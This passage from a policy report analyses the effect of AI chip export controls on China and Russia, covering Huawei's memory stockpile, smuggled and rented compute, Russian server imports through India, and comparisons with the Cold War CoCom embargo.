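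Chinese companies stockpiled HBM to prepare for a shortage. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that the South Korean company Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Most of these purchases were legal. Patel and colleagues also allege that traders later got around the ban by sending China nonworking chips with HBM attached.

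Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. It estimates this year's production by type of memory:

| Memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips depend on foreign HBM. Half avoid this dependence by using slower memory, which makes them suitable for processing a user's prompt but much less useful for generating the answer, where memory speed matters most.

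If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But in one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

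### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Many of Huawei's Ascend AI chips contain dies from Taiwan. TSMC made more than 2.9 million of these dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of US export controls. The order reached TSMC through an intermediary, so Huawei was not the customer of record.

Unlike the movement of servers through Malaysia, this scheme relied on TSMC manufacturing Huawei's own design, so nobody had to divert a finished Nvidia chip. The chance to stop it came when TSMC checked whom the design was for, since counting servers in a data center would not have exposed it.

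The scheme may have been worth more than all the smuggling of finished chips. A 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 0.77 H100e per chip:

1,450,000 × 0.77 ≈ 1.1 million H100e.

That is well above Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, but it is a maximum, because assembly ruins some dies and each chip also needs HBM. The stockpile did give Huawei access to enough HBM for about that many chips.

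TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei made in those years. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of the older 910Bs, which use one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of these dies, but ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips is a poor measure of what China could have manufactured alone.

Patel and colleagues suspected in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches. If so, that would leave SMIC more capacity for AI chips.

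### Huawei's largest data center

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By that ratio, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute that Chinese companies rent.

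The Horinger site uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent (H100e), while an actual H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. China can tolerate this inefficiency because it has plenty of electricity. The site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Before they took effect, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed sales there. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei or its domestic competitors, which can invest the money in better chips.

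Chinese customers may help Huawei as much by improving its software as by buying its chips. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way if Chinese AI companies have to get their models working on its Ascend chips. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. If Huawei's software becomes good enough, Chinese developers may have no reason to return to Nvidia, and Huawei could also sell its chips abroad.

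Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. The state's main chip investment fund dates from 2014, and Huawei released the first version of its Ascend software in 2018, four years before the AI chip controls. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this view, because Nvidia's market share did not recover when Washington relaxed its rules. This evidence is not conclusive, because years of American restrictions have given Beijing more reason to distrust American suppliers, and nobody knows how many H200s it would have let in without those restrictions.

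Another reply is that a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output, so more demand cannot help it much while it sells every chip it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates actual production at 1.5 million Ascends, so the shortage may have reduced Huawei's output by more than two thirds. Patel and colleagues strongly favor the controls, and their figure assumes that SMIC could have made all the dies. Even so, it shows why the argument about a protected market applies mainly to the ban on finished chips, since the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment directly reduce what Huawei can make.

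Both sides made forecasts that can now be compared with events in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations published a middle and a high forecast. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress.

| Source | Ascends in 2026 | Huawei's output compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | – |
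| Council on Foreign Relations, middle | 1 million | Nvidia's: under 3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 2 million | Nvidia's: 4% |
| Institute for Progress | – | All US production: 1–2% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | 1.5 million | Nvidia's: under 4% |

Supporters of the controls were right that Huawei would remain far behind, but most underestimated the company. Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of this year's Ascend chips use it. Huawei adapted to the shortage better than they expected, though the resulting chip is less versatile.

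Optimistic claims about Chinese chips were less accurate. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs. A year later, Huawei's output is still under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies continue to rent Nvidia chips abroad and try to import H200s. Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market, as the critics warned, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace what Nvidia would have sold.

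That could change as China's memory industry grows. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least thirteen times as much as in 2026. This would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If the controls strengthen Huawei in the long run, the harm to the United States will come mostly after 2030, while the shortage they cause is worst now.

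## What have Russia, Iran and North Korea been able to obtain?

Since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has bought fewer restricted electronics and paid more for them, but Western components still turn up in its weapons. The largest known delivery of AI chips to Russia is tiny compared with what smugglers have brought into China. There are no reliable figures for Iran or North Korea.

### How far did Russia's imports fall?

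The United States, the European Union, Japan and their partners keep a common list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons production, from integrated circuits to bearings and machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so analysts add up what other countries report selling to it. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, finds that imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and have not returned to their pre-war level. The countries that imposed the controls used to supply more than half of these imports. China now supplies 75 to 85 percent, up from 25 to 30 percent.

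Re:Russia, an analysis website, also found a 50 percent drop in the first months of the war, but it reports a fuller recovery. It concluded that by late 2022 Chinese front companies and false transit schemes had restored military industry's supply of critical components to pre-war levels. The two findings are compatible if weapons factories got the components they needed and civilian industry did not. The KSE figures also miss some trade. In an earlier edition of the tracker, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) note that the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the listed goods in 2023, publishes no usable data, and that China and Hong Kong appear to underreport.

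The routes have shifted as governments put pressure on one country after another. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found that shipments from Central Asia and the Caucasus were growing rapidly, though from a small base. By 2024 more countries were involved, and Thailand, Vietnam and Kyrgyzstan were selling Russia many more machine tools than before, according to RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine*. Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers of processors. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips are still Western products. This fits with *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024), which found that most of the electronics Russia imports still carry Western brands.

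Sanctions also make it hard for Russian importers to pay foreign suppliers. RUSI describes one way to do so without a Western bank handling the payment. The importer deposits rubles and receives A7A5, a digital token backed by rubles, then exchanges it for a token tied to the dollar and uses that to pay the supplier.

### What does Russia pay?

In 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for the listed goods than China's other customers did. Yet Risinger and Hilgenstock also find that Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war. One reason is that Russia pays its other suppliers much less. Another may be that the two figures use different baselines. Suppose China usually sells a component for $1, the world average is $3, and Russia pays China $4. The premium is 300 percent over China's usual price but only 33 percent over the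 world price. If Russia buys better versions than China's other customers do, part of the 300 percent reflects quality rather than a markup.

Price changes over time are less sensitive to this problem. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for restricted goods rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024 but by 9 percent for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Relative to other buyers, Russia's costs rose by

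1.87 ÷ 1.09 − 1 = 72 percent.

Fortune (2025), citing the same study, reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the price doubled. Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods.

Because prices rose, Russia's imports fell more in quantity than in value. If prices rose by 40 percent, half the former spending would buy only 36 percent of the former quantity. Machine tools, which Russia wanted most, are the only category in which it imports more than before the war. The controls raised the price of these tools but did not stop the purchases, and Russia pays China a premium of almost 300 percent for them.

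### Why are missile chips easier to get than AI servers?

Manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, most of them cheap parts for cars, appliances and machines, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Many of the foreign chips in Russian weapons are cheap parts like these. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 percent of them to the United States.

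In a hypothetical case where Russia builds 1,000 missiles with 200 foreign chips in each, it would need 200,000 chips, or one in every five million sold worldwide. At a normal price of $10 each, the chips would cost $2 million. At four times that price they would cost $8 million, still a small part of the cost of the missiles. Many companies make such chips, and distributors resell them to thousands of customers, so no exporter would notice the loss. The US Congress acknowledged in a 2018 law that controls by one country on widely available goods "generally are less effective."

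A cluster of 10,000 H100s requires 1,250 servers worth more than $300 million. Only a few companies design chips of this class, and TSMC makes most of them, so a large order from an unknown buyer stands out. The Carnegie Endowment observed that in Russia in 2023, processors for personal computers were still largely available but server equipment had become much harder to find.

The chips in a missile also only have to work once, while a training cluster has to keep thousands of chips running together for months. It needs spare parts, fast network equipment and people who can find faults. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. This makes a smuggled cluster less reliable, but not impossible. Chinese buyers evidently manage without that support, and Russia has its own server makers. *High performance on demand storage for inference support* (Moskovsky, 2026) lists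 a liquid-cooled server with eight H100s among the products of one of them, RSC Group.

### Nearly 9,000 H100s through India

Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a drugmaker in Mumbai, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, found the shipments in commercial trade records. Specifications for 998 of the servers list Nvidia H100s. This model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments contained at least

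998 × 8 = 7,984 H100e.

If the other 113 servers were the same, the total is 8,888 H100 equivalents. Some may have held comparable AMD chips, which would change the total only slightly.

Two Russian companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC, bought the servers, and the exports were legal under Indian rules, according to Tom's Hardware. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* notes that the company did not respond to the allegations. Both buyers were trading companies, so it is unclear who uses the servers.

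The Decoder values the shipments at $300 million, or $270,000 per server and $34,000 per chip. Megaspeed paid about the same in Southeast Asia, while smuggled H100s in China cost around $50,000 each. If the declared value is right, the exporter charged Russia almost no premium, though the trading companies may have added one before the servers reached their users.

Washington was able to close this route within months, but the servers had already reached Russia. Risinger and colleagues found that Russian imports from India in one category of electronics rose from at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. They do not mention the servers, but the timing suggests that the servers were part of the increase. In July the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks that they risked sanctions for handling such trade, and by September imports in the category had fallen to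 $7 million.

These servers have a little over 1 percent as much compute as smugglers brought into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If one operator linked them all, they could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven months.

### What other AI chips does Russia have?

Russia's publicly known machines are much smaller. Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer at the internet company Yandex, dates from before the war. bne IntelliNews reports that it has 1,592 "nodes" with A100s, which almost certainly means individual chips. Moscow State University's MSU-270 has around 100 accelerators of an unnamed type and a total speed of 400 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. That is about four petaflops per chip, which matches the H100's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity.

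HSE University in Moscow plans to open an AI cluster by the end of 2026 with 360 petaflops at 4-bit precision. Chips that support 4-bit arithmetic usually run it twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster would equal about 90 H100e, or about 45 if the figure includes the speedup from sparsity. Moskovsky reports that the Govorun supercomputer near Moscow received 16 H100s in 2024–2025.

| Machine or shipment | H100e |
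|---|---|
| Servers shipped through India | 8,000–9,000 |
| Chervonenkis | 500 |
| MSU-270 | about 100 |
| HSE University's planned cluster | 45–90 |
| Govorun upgrade | 16 |

The list is incomplete, since Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, have other machines. But the shipments through India contained more than ten times as much compute as the four listed machines combined. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs to Build Top 10* describes a Russian plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. The shipments through India were too small for even one of these.

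The Russian cloud company Selectel openly rents out restricted H100 and H200 chips. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that server parts arrive from Taiwan, China and South Korea through shell companies without a website or phone number. Ordinary companies' use of AI chips in the cloud grew sixfold in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), but the most common card among those surveyed was the A4000, a modest Nvidia workstation card.

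Sberbank's GigaChat models are indirect evidence of a larger stock. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion weights but uses only 36 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* states that Sberbank trained it on 14 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight and token:

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

About 1,000 H100s could complete Sberbank's final training run in three months. The hosting company immers.cloud says the model was trained on over 20 trillion tokens, which would raise the number of chips needed to at least 1,400. Sberbank would also have needed chips for experiments and to serve users, but the final run required less than a fifth of the compute that came through India.

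According to Sberbank's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the bank trained a newer version with 8-bit floating-point numbers throughout. The A100 has no hardware for this format, so Sberbank probably used H100s or similar chips, which the United States has barred from Russia since September 2022. On Sberbank's own tests, the model averages 60.1 points, against 61.0 for V3.2, an older model from China's DeepSeek.

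### Could China supply Russia?

During President Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. The bank has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank already uses some Chinese chips alongside a stockpile of Western ones. Large deliveries so far seem unlikely, because Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence that Huawei sells its Ascend chips abroad in significant numbers.

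China could change Russia's position with a small share of its chips. Huawei's production for 2026 amounts to about 880,000 H100e, and 1 percent of that would match everything Russia received through India. Beijing has little reason to offer it while its own companies are short of chips. Russia's supply could therefore be limited less by American enforcement than by how many chips China can spare.

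Renting compute abroad is a poor substitute for domestic compute when the work is sensitive. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, said in November 2025 that Russia prohibits putting confidential information into foreign models (ThePrint). Sending such information to a foreign data center would raise much the same concern. Vedyakhin also conceded that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing.

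### What about Iran and North Korea?

It is not known how many AI chips Iran or North Korea has. Small purchases are easy to miss, so the lack of a figure is not evidence that they have none. Twelve eight-chip servers, which would fit in a single truck, would give either country about as much compute as Russia's MSU-270 supercomputer.

Either country could buy chips in China, where dealers openly advertise restricted models. At $50,000 each, 100 H100s would cost $5 million. The buyer would also need only a discreet agent and a way to get a few crates across the border.

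Russia is a less promising source because it is short of AI chips itself, though it does have ways to move money. RUSI reports that in 2025 the United States exposed the use of Russian-linked cryptocurrency services to transfer funds between Russia and Iran-connected networks supporting the Houthis in Yemen. The same services could be used to pay for chips, but this case is not evidence that they have been.

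Renting is cheaper still. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, 1,000 H100s for three months would cost

1,000 × 2,160 hours × $2.35 ≈ $5 million.

A state could easily afford this, but it would have to hide behind a front company. Capacity was also scarce, and on-demand rentals were sold out.

### What would a large cluster take?

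*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, calculates that a mid-sized country could train its own model with as few as 350 H100s. It assumes the chips run at 55 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, the assumption used for GigaChat above, the same work would take almost 1,000 chips.

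The table compares such a cluster with two larger ones. The lower cost assumes the price of the servers that went through India, and the higher cost assumes the black-market price in China. Neither includes buildings or most of the network.

| H100s | Servers | Cost of servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | $34–50 million | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | $340–500 million | 14 MW |
| 32,000 | 4,000 | $1.1–1.6 billion | 45 MW |

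The largest cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. Russia can afford it, but would need more than three and a half times as many servers as it obtained through India, and that route closed after about five months. It would probably have to use several countries at once or persuade China to sell. Staffing the cluster would also be difficult. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes the emigration of huge numbers of specialists. The founder of Yandex now runs a company in the Netherlands that supplies AI compute to Microsoft. Russia's development of GigaChat suggests that enough engineers remain to operate a cluster of about a thousand chips, though running 32,000 together is much harder.

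Iran has less money to spare and would need intermediaries willing to order thousands of servers despite American sanctions. It has had capable technology companies. Kiselev writes that they flourished in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign competitors, but that members of the elite then seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up. A state program could hire some of their engineers, but it would have fewer experienced companies to rely on.

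North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, which could pay for the smallest cluster. Nearly all of the country's trade is with China, so the 4,000 servers in the largest cluster would almost certainly have to cross the Chinese border, where Beijing could stop them. That cluster would also need 45 megawatts of uninterrupted power, and North Korea is chronically short of electricity.

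## Do the lessons of CoCom carry over to AI chips?

Some of the lessons carry over. The Soviet Union evaded CoCom with front companies, false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and smugglers now use the same methods to supply China. But the Soviets mostly wanted products they could copy or equipment they could use in manufacturing, while Chinese companies need AI chips in bulk.

| | Soviet Union under CoCom | China and AI chips |
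|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many companies in up to 17 member states and some neutral ones | A few chip designers, led by Nvidia; TSMC makes most of the chips |
| Allied participation | Common lists, agreed by consensus | Separate deals between Washington and each government |
| Trade between the blocs | At most 10% of CoCom members' trade | China is the top trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
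| The target's industry | Isolated and centrally planned | Part of the world economy; makes its own AI chips, with older equipment |
| What the target acquired | Documents, samples to copy, production machinery | Finished chips, rented compute, memory |
| Who acquired it | Intelligence services, the trade ministry, hired Western traders | Mostly brokers and private companies |
| Useful life | Many years for machine tools, fewer for computers | A few years |

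Export controls are harder to maintain when there are many suppliers, because each is tempted to sell what the others are selling. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba Machine turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling similar milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. Nvidia has few foreign rivals whose sales could tempt it in the same way.

### The case for pessimism

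Lind and Mastanduno argue that three problems weakened CoCom and that all three will be worse with China. One is that controls expand, because many technologies have both civilian and military uses, American officials like to use export bans to punish unrelated behavior, and politicians don't want to look soft on a rival. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, members of Congress were outraged that its troops had arrived in trucks built at a plant with Western equipment, although nobody had considered trucks strategic before. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists give officials more licenses to examine and allies more reason to ask for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year in the 1970s.

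The American rules on AI have followed this pattern in part. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how they spread from chips to chipmaking equipment and cloud services, and in 2026 to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. In April 2026 a House committee advanced more export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Yet Washington has also opened a legal route for selling China the H200, a much better chip than any it allowed Nvidia to sell there in 2024. The rules now cover more kinds of goods but are less strict about some of the most important ones.

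The second problem is evasion. Lind and Mastanduno cite US officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while exposing it can take years. Moscow used front companies too, and the West German traders who worked for it ran dozens of them. Mastanduno therefore goes too far when he says, in the Texas National Security Review interview *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), that the Soviet Union could never have set up such companies because it had no private firms in the world economy. But Chinese companies can set them up themselves, in countries where they already do a lot of legitimate business. They can also rent computing power abroad, which the Soviets could not do.

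The third is conflict among allies. CoCom members quarreled even though most of them belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union. To keep Britain in the system, Washington let it sell its slower computers to the East, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfill their contracts anyway.

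Allies now have more to lose from joining export controls than they did under CoCom, because China can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The Netherlands also does not face a direct military threat from China as it once did from the Soviet Union. Because the United States negotiates with one government at a time, its partners' rules take effect later than its own. Chinese companies have used these delays to stockpile chipmaking equipment.

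Lind and Mastanduno add that China makes much better use of what it obtains than the Soviet Union did. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a complete factory it had built for the Soviets to make a type of computer memory. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the plant's rated output as 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) found that imported Western equipment fell far short of its potential, largely because the Soviets took so long to put it to use. By contrast, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used older lithography machines to produce chips that many Americans had thought it could not make.

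Lind and Mastanduno also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that rivaled American ones, although it had trained the model on fewer and less advanced chips. This shows that Chinese engineers can cope with a shortage of chips, but the shortage may still put them at a disadvantage, because American companies can use the same efficient methods on more chips.

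### The case that CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry call CoCom the longest case study of high-tech export controls and write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked," though they call enforcement its Achilles' heel and note that only one breach, the Toshiba case, drew a strong response from Washington. But CoCom was in place before transistors transformed telecommunications, so it reinforced an existing US lead. Soviet computer makers also sold little even within the Eastern bloc, and the Soviet Union attracted few foreign engineers who could have passed on knowledge that wasn't in manuals.

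The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) also reports a consensus that CoCom made a meaningful contribution. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls the controls successful but adds that they were much easier to apply because the communist economies were isolated. Merton calls the Soviet lobbying campaign against the controls perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they hurt the Soviet Union. Moscow would probably not have lobbied so hard against controls it could easily evade.

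None of this measures how much of the Western lead came from the embargo. Galeev and Sastry themselves later describe CoCom's results as "mixed." The two camps mostly agree that much technology leaked, the Soviet economy wasted a good part of it, and the West stayed ahead, but they disagree about how much credit the controls deserve.

Galeev and Sastry disagree with Mastanduno less about China than about CoCom. Galeev and Sastry think expectations for today's controls should probably be tempered. Mastanduno expects the controls to make a modest contribution at best, but considers them worth the effort if Washington keeps the list of controlled items short. The practical disagreement is about institutions. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral enforcement and a system for tracking chips. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because it would force governments to choose between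 Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join.

### Why quantity matters more for AI chips

When a state can copy something, the first one it obtains is worth far more than the second. The 1985 white paper that Gates mailed out lists a complete set of machinery for making printed circuit boards, which the Soviets copied for eleven assembly lines in their missile, tank and radar industries. Customs officers who stop nine out of ten such shipments have still failed if the tenth gets through. If a state makes 20 independent attempts to obtain an item, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

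1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent.

At the same 10 percent success rate, a state that ordered 100,000 H100s would get about 10,000. The controls would deny it 90 percent of the computing power it wanted, even though they would fail to keep a blueprint secret.

This reasoning depends on China being unable to copy the H100. Even a perfect plan of the chip's 80 billion transistors would not solve the main problem, which is manufacturing. Huawei lacks a leading-edge factory and enough high-bandwidth memory, and obtaining a smuggled H100 would not supply either.

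Soviet weapons programs also needed far fewer chips than a large training run does. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for "high-priority, low-volume" projects and that everyone else would face shortages.

The supercomputer is the nearest Cold War equivalent of an AI cluster. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) found supercomputers relatively easy to track because the leading manufacturers had installed only a few hundred each. Ordinary microprocessors were much harder to control, since factories made hundreds of thousands of them and a smuggler could pack hundreds into a suitcase. AI chips have features of both. Nvidia makes millions of them, so a few thousand can disappear without attracting attention, but a company that wants to train a large model has to put thousands together in a building with a large power supply.

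Goodman and colleagues also concluded that the least risky way to let Russians use Western supercomputers was remote access to a government-run machine in the United States or another NATO country. Russian engineers could not take it apart, and the West could cut them off in a conflict. This made sense when the main fear was that Moscow would copy the machine or divert it to military work. For AI, remote access provides the computing power that the controls are supposed to limit. The owner can still cut off the customer, but cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

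Small leaks still matter when a buyer needs few chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that found China's nuclear weapons laboratory using American chips, some of which were for sale on a Chinese shopping site. A laboratory that simulates explosions may need far fewer chips than a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people. No plausible export control could keep a few hundred chips from such a laboratory.

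A more general objection to treating AI chips as bulk goods is that the models they produce can be copied without limit, which makes a cluster more like the circuit board machinery. The 10,000 H100s in the example could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little under ten months, and the state could then copy the weights to as many computers as it liked. So a leak can matter enormously once it is large enough for a particular training run, and chips beyond that number add less.

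The ability to copy a model's weights makes a small stock of chips more valuable, but quantity still matters. Each copy of the model needs chips to run on, so the number of people or machines that can use it at once depends on how many chips the state has. A rival with ten times as many chips could also have finished the same training run in a month and moved on to the next model.

### Can the two leaks be compared?

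Nobody has calculated an overall leakage rate for CoCom, and the surviving records do not make it possible. Calculating one requires a count of the controlled goods that got through and a total to compare it with. The Soviet records mix manuals, radar parts and furnaces, many of which no Western government restricted, and include some legal purchases. For AI chips, both the amount that got through and the total can be expressed in H100 equivalents (H100e).

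The records do allow partial measures. According to the white paper, the Soviets obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year through the program that sought items to copy. About 700 a year were embargoed products with both civilian and military uses. If each product was one piece, these made up 7 to 12 percent of the hardware. These figures do not measure the share of embargoed goods that CoCom stopped, because they count only what the Soviets obtained.

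Soviet collectors met a third of their requests each year, which is the closest thing to a success rate. A rough equivalent for China is the share of the chips it would have bought without controls that it obtained through smuggling. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The same share of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be 4 to 5 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would therefore have met 13 to 17 percent of this hypothetical demand.

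The Soviet figure includes items collectors obtained openly, so a fairer comparison adds the chips China rented abroad or bought legally. ChinaTalk's estimates put these at about 1.5 million H100e, which raises the total to 2.1 million, or roughly half of demand. China may have obtained a larger share of what it wanted from abroad than the Soviet Union did, mostly by means that were legal at the time. The comparison is loose, because a Soviet request could be for one document or a whole production line, and China's share of the AI boom might have differed from its earlier share of Nvidia's sales.

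Chip quantities support the same conclusion. The CIA cited an estimate that companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times lower. That would be 60,000 to 600,000 chips, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the Western figure, even with all the Western equipment in Soviet chip factories. China's smuggled AI chips alone equal about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. The CIA had only fragmentary information on Soviet output, but its estimate would have to be several times too low for Soviet production to reach 3 percent of the Western figure.

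### Which lessons still apply?

CoCom's record is good evidence that determined buyers will get some of what they want, but not that a leaky embargo must fail, because the leaks that hurt the West most involved secrets and machines that the Soviets could use repeatedly. AI chips lose value quickly. If the world's compute doubles every year, a smuggled stock equal to 3 percent of it will fall to less than 1 percent in two years. Smugglers have to keep bringing in more chips to maintain China's position, which gives investigators more chances to catch them.

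CoCom was helped by the weaknesses of Soviet industry, which wasted much of the technology it obtained and stayed years behind because it relied on copying. This does not apply to China, where a company can use a smuggled H100 as soon as it arrives, with software its engineers already know. Galeev and Sastry see a parallel in the inefficient stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments, but this is a minor weakness compared with those of the Soviet economy. Today's controls therefore depend more on keeping chips out than CoCom did.

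CoCom's lesson about production equipment applies almost unchanged. By 1985 the Soviets had shifted from obtaining chips to obtaining the machines that make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology*. A lithography machine that reaches China can help make chips for years, and China is far better able to use it than the Soviet Union was. In the interview with Texas National Security Review, Lind suggested judging China's progress by whether it can mass-produce advanced chips with few defects, and compared a few successful samples to a carmaker's concept car.

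Allied cooperation matters most for chipmaking equipment. American law reaches nearly every advanced AI chip, and South Korean companies have cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with it, although South Korea has no such law. For chipmaking machines, the United States depends much more on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of them and earn money from servicing those already in China. A new CoCom would therefore add little to the controls on finished chips. It could do more to strengthen the controls on equipment, but those would also cost the allies most.

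## How much more could a state obtain if it ran the evasion itself, and what would stop it?

For-profit smugglers have brought several hundred thousand AI chips into China. A government that ran the smuggling itself could add money, patience and an intelligence service. By a rough calculation, it might obtain three times as much computing power a year as smugglers did in 2025. That estimate depends heavily on how large an order sellers will accept without becoming suspicious.

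### Does Beijing direct the trade?

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state tolerates chip smuggling rather than directing it. Lawyers told the Financial Times that companies in China may receive and resell restricted Nvidia chips as long as they pay the import tariffs, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth 1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Shipping the chips to China breaks American law, but Chinese law treats them like any other import.

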